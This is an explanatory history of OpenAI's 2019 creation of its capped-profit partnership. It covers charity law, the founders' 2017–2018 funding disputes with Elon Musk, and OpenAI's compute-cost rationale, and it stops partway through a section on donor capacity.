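# The creation of OpenAI's capped-profit company in 2019

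## OpenAI as a nonprofit, and the legal terms needed to follow the 2019 change

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory that had been a nonprofit since 2015, announced a company called OpenAI LP. The company could take money from investors and pay them a limited profit, while the nonprofit's board kept control. People still argue over whether a charity was entitled to use its donations this way. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, rejected a lawsuit on the matter by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits.

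### The 2015 founding

The founders introduced OpenAI in a public post on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) stated that its goal was to develop artificial intelligence for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. Greg Brockman was chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever was research director. The founders planned to encourage researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. In the copy of the announcement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's own page today.

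In an email of May 2015, Altman proposed a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, but in which "the people working on it get startup-like compensation if it works". Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) include the email as evidence in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter in which law professors, former OpenAI employees and others opposed a later restructuring.

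OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) as a charity in California. Under the certificate, OpenAI's "specific purpose" was to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence. The technology would benefit the public, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The words "seek to" and "when applicable" make the open-source promise a weak one. The certificate does not mention artificial general intelligence. The purpose that Hedley and colleagues quote from OpenAI's articles, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, comes from an amendment of April 2020, a year after OpenAI LP began.

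OpenAI applied for federal tax exemption in September 2016 and received it that November. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the tax authorities that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". Both plans later changed. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw nothing improper in this because plans may change and OpenAI had reported the changes on its annual returns. If he is right, the application is weak evidence that OpenAI broke an obligation, and the certificate and general charity law matter more.

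Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found the founding phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every one until the filing for 2024. Five of the filings with the phrase cover years when OpenAI LP existed.

OpenAI wrote in the 2015 post that its funders, including Altman, Musk, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, "have committed $1 billion". The tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* give a much smaller figure for the amount it received.

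| Year | Contributions received | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |

That makes about $96.9 million in three years, less than a tenth of the announced $1 billion. OpenAI had said in 2015 that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the billion in the next few years, so the gap alone is not evidence that anyone broke a pledge. At the end of 2018, the nonprofit's net assets would have covered only about two weeks of spending at that year's rate.

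Giving also grew less steadily than it appears. In its *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for 2018, OpenAI explained that $20 million of that year's contributions came from a pledge made in 2017. If that money is counted in 2017, contributions fell from $53.2 million that year to $29.9 million in 2018. Critics often use a larger total, $130.5 million, which includes another $33.6 million received in 2019. Musk's share was $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

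### What a charity may and may not do

A business corporation has shareholders, who own it, elect its directors and can receive its profits, but a charity has no owners. OpenAI has no stock under its certificate, and its directors elect and can remove one another under the bylaws filed in 2017. An outsider therefore cannot buy enough votes to replace the board, and the charity has no shares to offer an investor or a new employee.

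What a charity owns must stay with its purpose. OpenAI's certificate makes its property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes listed there, and if the corporation closes, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government for public use. Founders who change their minds may dissolve a charity, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* explains, but they cannot take back its assets. (California calls most of its charities "public benefit corporations". In Delaware the same name means a kind of for-profit company, the form OpenAI's business took in 2025, and it has that second meaning from here on.)

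Tax law also prohibits private inurement, the passing of a charity's earnings to insiders. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, states in *Inurement/private benefit* that no part of the net earnings may go to "any private shareholder or individual". Insiders are people who can influence how the charity uses its money through their position, such as founders, directors and key employees. Real control matters more than job titles, according to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025). Even a deal that makes money for the charity can be inurement if those in charge failed to protect its interests and deal with the insider at arm's length.

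Insiders may still receive reasonable pay, but not a share of the charity's profits. OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, which is lawful if comparable work would cost as much on the open market. An insider who receives an excess benefit owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if he or she does not correct it in time. The charity can also lose its tax exemption.

Gains to outsiders fall under a looser rule on what tax lawyers call private benefit. The IRS allows these gains if they are a necessary by-product of the charitable work and small compared with the public good it does. In one IRS example, an organisation that preserved a lake for public recreation kept its exemption, even though it could not do this without helping the people who owned land on the shore. A group of neighbours who beautified their own city block did not qualify, because the main effect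 was to improve their own property. An investor with no say in running OpenAI looks more like a lakeside landowner than an insider, but nobody could know in 2019 how small the investor's gain would be compared with the public's.

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, so state attorneys general are mainly responsible for policing it. *California Government Code Section 12598* (State of California, 2024) gives that state's Attorney General the "primary responsibility" for protecting charitable assets. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). California requires a charity to register within thirty days of first receiving assets, but OpenAI, which received its first in January 2016, did not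 register until August 2017. Critics later asked both attorneys general to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to California's Attorney General that there was no factual or legal basis for claims that it had breached a charitable trust or its tax-exempt status.

### The limited partnership

A charity may also own or run a business, provided the arrangement serves the charity's purpose. The business OpenAI set up in 2019 was a limited partnership, which has two kinds of partner. A general partner manages the business and is liable for its debts. Limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profits. They do not manage the business, and they can lose no more than they put in.

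Suppose Ana opens a bakery as general partner, and Ben and Carla each put in $50,000 as limited partners. Under their contract, the partnership agreement, Ben and Carla split the first $300,000 of profit equally, and Ana gets everything after that. Ana hires the staff, sets the prices and decides when to pay profits out. If the bakery makes $1 million over its life, Ben and Carla get $150,000 each, three times what they invested, and Ana gets $700,000. If it closes with $80,000 of unpaid bills, Ben and Carla each lose their $50,000, and the creditors can pursue Ana for the $80,000.

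OpenAI LP had roughly this structure, with a charity in Ana's place. The nonprofit acted as general partner through an entity it controlled. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and any returns above their agreed limits belonged to the nonprofit.

Putting a charity in Ana's position creates a legal difficulty. Ana would ordinarily owe Ben and Carla a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for their benefit rather than her own, whereas a charity has to act for its charitable purpose. Before 1980 the IRS considered the two duties incompatible, according to its staff training text *Housing Partnership Agreements*. It changed its position after losing *Plumstead Theatre Society, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1982) in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Plumstead Theatre Society, a charity, had financed a play by becoming general partner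 in a partnership with private investors, and the court let it keep its tax exemption. The investors held no shares or offices in the society, and the partnership agreement left "full management control" with the charity.

The IRS later settled on a two-part test: whether the partnership furthers the charity's purposes, and whether its terms leave the charity free to pursue them. OpenAI's 2019 design follows this pattern closely. But the charity in the Plumstead case had raised money for one play, while OpenAI moved most of its staff into the partnership, so the case supports the form of OpenAI's arrangement better than its scale.

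### Why venture investors want large multiples

Ben and Carla might be happy to triple their money on a bakery, but venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, would turn down the same terms for a laboratory with no product. Most venture investments fail, so the few successes have to cover the losses.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies. If seven return nothing and two return only the original $10 million each, the tenth has to return $280 million, or 28 times the investment, for the fund to triple its $100 million. If a venture succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, an investor breaks even on average only when success pays 1/*p* times the stake. That is 10 times the stake for a one-in-ten chance and 100 times for a one-in-a-hundred chance, before any compensation for waiting.

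A limit on profit therefore costs a venture investor more than it first seems to, because it reduces returns only on the rare successes that have to make up for the fund's failures. A low limit could make an investment with long odds worthless on average, even if the laboratory eventually did very well. For this reason, OpenAI LP capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a level OpenAI (2019) called "commensurate with the risks in front of us".

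### The Charter of April 2018

OpenAI published a statement of principles called the Charter two months after Musk left the board and eleven months before it created the new company. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on economic performance, not on whether a machine thinks or understands. The Charter didn't say how to test whether a system met the definition, or who would decide. That mattered little in a statement of principles, but would matter a good deal in a contract with money depending on it. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this goal.

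OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This resembles the legal position of a charity whose beneficiaries are the public, but the Charter was OpenAI's own declaration and had no legal force of its own that year. It gained some in 2019, when investors and employees of OpenAI LP had to sign agreements that put the company's obligation to the Charter ahead of their financial stakes.

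The next sentence in the Charter contains an early sign of the 2019 change. OpenAI expected to need "to marshal substantial resources", and promised to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It did not say where the resources would come from. The Charter did not rule out private investors, but a reader in 2018 could have taken the passage as a plea for larger donations. OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough, which committed it to keeping up with much richer competitors. It was somewhat less committed to openness than in 2015. It still published most of its research, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

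OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate precautions. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned or estimate its chances, so in practice the decision lay with OpenAI's own leadership. The promise was still a risk for investors, because keeping it could mean giving up the race, and the profits, just as success came within reach. According to Index.vn, OpenAI's 2026 principles no longer include the promise.

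## The search for a way to raise more money, 2017–2018

When OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, its founders had been arguing for nine months about how to pay for their work. Most of what outsiders know about the argument comes from emails, texts and private notes that became public through Musk's lawsuit. Each side chose which passages to publicise, so their dates and surrounding text matter.

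### Why donations no longer seemed enough

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers helped, but mattered less than ideas from good researchers. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, he explained that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, so an experiment could be a hundred times larger and take about as long. He thought a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times as large as before.

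A month later, Sutskever estimated the costs in an email. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Together, that was about half of what the nonprofit received in 2017. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, or roughly 300 years of donations at the 2017 rate. The figure was a guess, and in the same email he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. But $10 billion remained the founders' target in later discussions.

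OpenAI (2025) told the court that by 2017 it clearly needed more capital than donations could supply. Musk held much the same view at the time. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). After a meeting in July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. These messages fit poorly with Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which alleges that Altman and Brockman set out to make OpenAI a moneymaking business and "pressed Musk to agree".

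On 21 July Brockman sent Musk a three-stage plan: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at a later date. Three weeks later an OpenAI program beat leading human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

### Musk's terms for a for-profit company

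The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a public benefit corporation, which they called a "B-corp". Musk wanted to own most of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI and later joined its board, told Brockman that Musk seemed fairly immovable on owning 50 to 60 percent.

Brockman and Sutskever were ready to give Musk a majority of the shares. The Verge describes a draft ownership table that gave Musk 51.2 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each. Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, attributed the table to Brockman and Sutskever. They were much less willing to give Musk control. Zilis had noted in August that their one fixed condition was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control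 for the first two or three years if he then had to share it. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

In an email in mid-September, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other three founders hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve or perhaps sixteen members and his share of the votes would fall to a quarter. OpenAI summarises his demand as "absolute control", which leaves out this planned dilution. But his proposal also required all but one of the existing directors to consent to each new director. Any two directors could therefore have blocked an appointment, so Musk, with the right to name four, could have stopped the dilution whenever he wanted.

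The two sides give different accounts of why Musk wanted control. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says Musk told them he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI wrote these recollections while it was Musk's opponent in a lawsuit. Zilis gave a more sympathetic reason in August 2017, when she told Birchall that Musk wanted control to stop the company "going squirrely". Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that Musk testified at trial that he had found his co-founders "somewhat disingenuous" in these talks. He thought they wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible.

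On 15 September 2017 Birchall, on Musk's instructions, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as the proposed new form of OpenAI. The registration is OpenAI's best evidence that Musk did not object in principle to a for-profit OpenAI, though it is weaker evidence that he would have accepted one run by other people.

The meaning of the phrase "philanthropic endeavor" in these talks is also in dispute. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), the judge in the case, wrote in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Musk had insisted throughout that OpenAI remain one. According to the notes of the September call, which OpenAI later published at greater length, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially" philanthropic and also a B-corp or an ordinary corporation, and said the nonprofit should still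 exist "in some form". He was describing the new company's purpose, not asking for OpenAI to remain only a charity.

### The refusal

Sutskever and Brockman rejected the terms on 20 September in an email to Musk and Altman. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever he intended now. They pointed out that he had demanded to be chief executive while saying he hated the job. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

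They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk on control earlier. The admission is useful evidence about their motives because they made it to Musk himself, years before any lawsuit.

Musk answered within ten minutes. He told them they could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Birchall had already held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million in August, and Musk had told him to keep doing so. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman said through Zilis that he too would like to continue with it. Musk later based his fraud claim on these assurances. Zilis had warned him in the same week that Brockman and Sutskever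 knew they would have to guarantee that they would not "go off doing something else".

### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes during these months, and Musk's lawyers obtained them for the lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the passages most damaging to OpenAI. In September 2017 Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and that "the true answer is that we want him out". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

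Musk contends that his co-founders wanted to get rich and told him they were happy with a nonprofit so that he would keep donating. His lawyer Marc Toberoff spoke of "knowingly false assurances" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk's side relied especially on Brockman's remark that if they committed to the nonprofit and "three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Brockman also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

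OpenAI answers that "commit" referred to a particular offer. In early October, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to leave for a time, and signing an agreement not to poach staff. On OpenAI's account, Brockman was explaining that they should refuse because it would be dishonest to accept the terms and then set up a company anyway. They never accepted them. In the next lines of the entry, he wrote that they could truthfully tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. His first choice was a B-corp with suitable controls, followed by a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and then quitting to do something of their own. He also recorded that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

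The fuller text changes the meaning of the line about a lie by showing that Brockman was declining to make a promise. It does less to change the meaning of another line, in which he imagined a fight over a conversion and predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of hiding their wish for a for-profit that left him out. OpenAI maintains that the founders had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a B-corp. If so, it is hard to see why Brockman wrote "correctly". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) reports that the judge thought the notes were open to several interpretations, some perhaps innocent and one supporting fraud. That was enough to send the question to a jury.

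The meaning of Brockman's entry about $1 billion depends partly on its date. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, placed it days after Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers dated it only to September and quoted it alongside a complaint that "accepting Elon's terms" would ruin "the economics", which sounds more as if Musk's offer was still open. If Brockman wrote the entry before 20 September, he was considering his share in a company that Musk was also trying to create, but if he wrote it afterwards, it contradicts his assurance to Musk. In either case he was thinking about his own fortune. He testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

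### More donations, a coin offering or Tesla

OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the moment and looked for larger gifts. Musk supported the attempt but expected it to fail. According to Brockman's notes of their November meeting, Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash, and predicted that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and the nonprofit received about a third of that. Brockman also wrote in November that more money would not speed up the work just then, so the founders were worried about a future shortage. Altman told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in the effective altruism movement, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

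In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold its own cryptocurrency to the public to raise $10 billion. OpenAI claims that Musk agreed to this in mid-January and then changed his mind. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* says he rejected it outright. In an email on 31 January, Musk wrote that he had "considered the ICO approach" and would not support it because it would cost OpenAI its credibility. The email is consistent with both accounts. Brockman replied that the founders had come to the same view.

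Musk preferred Tesla, his car company. According to OpenAI, he began to argue for a merger a few weeks after the September talks collapsed, and offered a budget of $1 billion straight away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired for Tesla in June 2017, made the detailed case in an email described by The Verge. He argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale of Google, then an $800 billion company. Continuing to publish its research might even help Google, which could copy any advance and apply it at greater scale. Becoming a business would attract investors, but building a product would distract the researchers, and the investors might push in the wrong direction. So he proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI would help to finish Tesla's self-driving system, and car sales would pay for the research.

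Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google. His *Second Amended Complaint* describes him as having "briefly toyed" with the idea, but he advocated it for several months. Sutskever did not want to be locked into Tesla, and OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. When discussing a purchase through Tesla in September, Sutskever and Brockman had also objected that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns conflicted with OpenAI's mission.

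The table sets out the options and the reasons the founders gave for dropping each one.

| Option | When | Why the founders dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger with Cerebras, a chip startup | July–September 2017 | Discussion moved on to OpenAI's own structure; Brockman and Sutskever expected any purchase to go through Tesla |
| Ordinary corporation beside the charity | Suggested by Musk in 2015, discussed in September 2017 | Sutskever thought such a company would not be bound to the mission |
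| Public benefit corporation led by Musk | August–September 2017 | Musk could have kept control of AGI |
| Larger donations | Late 2017 onwards | Founders doubted that donors would ever give $10 billion |
| Coin offering | January 2018 | Loss of credibility |
| Merger with Tesla | Late 2017–February 2018 | Tesla's duty to its shareholders; staff unwilling |

The remaining option was a for-profit company under the charity. In November, Brockman's first choice had been a benefit corporation, and Musk's departure removed the main obstacle to one, but OpenAI chose a limited partnership with capped returns. In an October 2022 text, Altman explained to Musk that OpenAI had needed a great deal of capital, and that he had seen no other structure that would raise it and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity".

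Brockman replied to Musk on 31 January 2018 that the people he had met had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investment. He wrote that pay was almost the only reason staff were leaving OpenAI, and that it hoped to grow to 900 people by the end of 2020. Altman, he said, was working on "a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering". He also wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. Musk later relied on this promise, and OpenAI on the mention of a new fundraising structure.

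Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff on 20 February 2018 and left the board the next day. According to OpenAI, he told the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He agreed to keep donating and advising, and paid just under $10 million towards OpenAI's offices over the next three years. He also texted Zilis that he wanted her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information coming, while he tried to move three or four of its people to Tesla.

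### SummerSafe, L.P., and who knew about the plan

The earliest published evidence of the profit cap dates from 25 March 2018, about a month after Musk left, when Altman proposed selling equity with a "fixed maximum return". The *Second Amended Complaint* argues that such a novel plan must have been in preparation since the summer of 2017, which would make the September assurances false. This is an inference from how finished the proposal looked. The founders were certainly designing a for-profit that summer, but Musk was one of the people working on it.

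In the same month, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI would launch a venture selling AI-training hardware and related services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans", and could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. Scott was reacting to a hardware business, which is not quite what OpenAI LP became, but critics later raised the same worry.

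Some donors knew about the for-profit talks. Karnofsky had heard about them in 2017, and in April 2018 Zilis told Musk that the first funding round would probably be "largely Reid money", meaning Reid Hoffman, one of the funders named in 2015. There is much less evidence about what smaller donors or ordinary employees knew. According to OpenAI, the staff at Musk's farewell heard that it hoped to raise billions, but it is unclear when most of them learned that investors would receive a return.

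On 31 August 2018, Altman emailed Musk a term sheet for OpenAI LP, asked for feedback, and added that he did not expect to take any equity. The first page carried a warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Zilis forwarded the email to Birchall, who called the plan a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fitted OpenAI's talk of a noble cause. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk did not respond.

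OpenAI formed the partnership on 19 September 2018 under the name SummerSafe, L.P., according to Musk's *Complaint* (2024). OpenAI GP, L.L.C., named for the role of general partner, was formed the same day. These dates are consistent with OpenAI's own account that it decided on a for-profit subsidiary in 2018. The partnership had existed for almost six months when OpenAI announced it in March 2019. The public would have had no reason to connect the name SummerSafe with OpenAI, although the term sheet sent to Musk in August already used the name OpenAI LP.

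By the end of the year Musk had lost interest in OpenAI as a rival to Google. In November he wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he still gave some money and received updates from Altman every few weeks. On 17 December Altman told Musk that OpenAI was arranging to move its computing from Google to Microsoft and had enough money for about two years. The nonprofit's own reserves were nearly gone, so Altman was probably counting money that investors had promised to the partnership. Altman also offered to discuss fundraising, but preferred not to do it by email.

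Musk wrote on 26 December that OpenAI had no chance of mattering beside Google and its laboratory DeepMind without a dramatic change: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. OpenAI treats the message as encouragement to create the capped-profit company, but Musk did not mention what kind of organisation should raise the money. He had had the term sheet for almost four months by then, and the message would have been an obvious place to object to a for-profit partnership.

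Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk's only recorded request, on 11 March, was that OpenAI "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". Musk lost his lawsuit in 2026 because he had sued too late, a question that depended partly on what he knew in March 2019. He knew by then that the company existed and that investors' profits would be limited. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him either how high the limit was or that OpenAI was moving "substantially all" of the nonprofit's assets into the new company.

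## The reasons OpenAI gave in March 2019

Brockman and Sutskever wrote the announcement of 11 March 2019. It made a short case for the new company and left readers to fill in some of the steps. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. The strongest AI systems use the most computation.
2. Staying at the front of the field will therefore cost billions of dollars.
3. Good researchers expect equity like a start-up's, which a charity cannot give them.
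4. Donors will not give billions of dollars.
5. No existing legal form strikes the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.
6. OpenAI therefore needs a new kind of company, part nonprofit and part for-profit.

OpenAI did not say outright that donations would fall short. It wrote that it wanted "to increase our ability to raise capital", which the technology news site TechCrunch took as an admission that a nonprofit was unlikely to raise enough. The argument also assumes that OpenAI should stay at the forefront of AI, as it had committed to do in its Charter. Someone who thought a charity should study AI safety on a smaller budget could agree with OpenAI about the costs and still oppose creating the new company.

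### Computation

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it had learned firsthand that "the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power", in addition to new algorithms. Its main published evidence was its 2018 study *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which estimated how much computation researchers had used to train well-known systems. The study measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Training AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, took about 300,000 times as much.

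OpenAI made the estimates in two ways. Where it knew a network's design, it counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058. OpenAI aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is enough to measure growth by a factor of 300,000.

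That growth amounts to a doubling every three and a half months, or roughly a factor of ten each year. Carey (2018) called the rate "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. In a later addendum, OpenAI found that computation had doubled only about every two years before 2012. At that pace, it would have grown about sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

The study is good evidence that the largest experiments were using much more computation than before. It is weaker evidence that computation made the systems good, because OpenAI chose results that had "used a lot of compute for their time". OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design OpenAI used for its own language models. OpenAI estimated that training the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Its estimate for an earlier Google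 translation system was almost 900 times as large. A laboratory with a modest budget could still have a major idea in 2017, though it might have been unable to test the idea at full scale.

Sutskever was more categorical on the day of the announcement. In a Reddit comment that TechCrunch quoted, he wrote that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge, let alone build AGI, "without us massively increasing our compute investment". He had privately reached this view by mid-2017. OpenAI's later language models, each trained with far more computation than the last, supported the claim better than any evidence available in March 2019.

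### The cost of staying at the front

OpenAI expected to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, but it did not publish a budget. In the 2018 study, it had estimated that the largest training runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, and that a single run cost much less because the owner could reuse the chips.

Hardware would cost billions of dollars only if the trend continued. If the largest training run in 2018 needed $5 million of hardware and computation grew tenfold every year, the largest run in 2021 would need a thousand times as much computation. Even if the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled every two years, the hardware for that run would cost about $1.8 billion. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that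 it would stop soon.

It also wrote that the growth would continue "if sufficient economic incentive exists". Laboratories were partly creating the trend by spending more, and the new company would allow OpenAI to do the same. The cost of staying at the front therefore depended on how much OpenAI and its competitors were willing to pay, and a better-funded OpenAI could raise it for everyone.

OpenAI's costs were rising quickly by then. It spent $30.6 million on cloud computing in 2018, or 59 percent of its total spending, according to the tax return reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. In 2017 it spent $12.9 million on everything other than pay, including computing. Total spending rose by $22.9 million from 2017 to 2018 while spending on pay fell slightly, so computing accounted for most of the increase.

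Part of the problem was that OpenAI had to rent its computers. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out that many of its corporate rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computing. Kahn also reported an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 alone had cost millions of dollars. These figures make a good case that OpenAI needed hundreds of millions of dollars, but the case that it needed billions rested on a forecast.

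### Researchers and equity

OpenAI wanted to "attract employees with startup-like equity". Altman had suggested giving staff something like equity in his May 2015 email, before OpenAI existed, so the rising cost of computation cannot be the whole explanation.

Kahn reported that leading machine-learning experts earned mid to high six-figure salaries, and sometimes more than $1 million. OpenAI paid at that level too. The tax data in ProPublica include these amounts for four of its senior people:

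| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $749,000 | $175,000 | $263,000 |
| John Schulman | $275,000 | $719,000 | $542,000 | $467,000 |
| Diederik Kingma | $173,000 | $546,000 | $385,000 | not listed |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,000 | $175,000 | $42,000 |

Most of the staff had moved to OpenAI LP by then, and the 2019 figures combine pay from the nonprofit with pay from related organisations. These figures would not normally include the value of a new interest in the partnership.

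OpenAI's highest salary fell from $1.9 million in 2016 to $542,000 in 2018. This fits Brockman's complaint to Musk that pay was almost the only reason people were leaving. Donors had to fund every dollar of salary, whereas a company can grant equity without spending cash. Schulman's cash pay fell in the year the new company opened, as one would expect if equity had replaced some of it.

But Sutskever stayed at OpenAI in 2018 for less than a tenth of his 2016 pay. He may have cared more about the work than the money, or expected a stake in the company OpenAI was then designing. The tax returns do not show why he stayed or how many people turned down jobs at OpenAI.

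Altman also had a more general reason for liking equity. On 28 January 2019, six weeks before the announcement, he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019) that the joint stock corporation was the most important invention of the Industrial Revolution. He thought it had let large groups work towards a common goal by aligning the incentives of investors, risk takers and workers. A charity cannot align incentives this way because it cannot share its profits.

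### What donors could give

If "billions" meant only $2 billion over five years, OpenAI would have needed $400 million a year, about eight times the $49.9 million it received in contributions in 2018.

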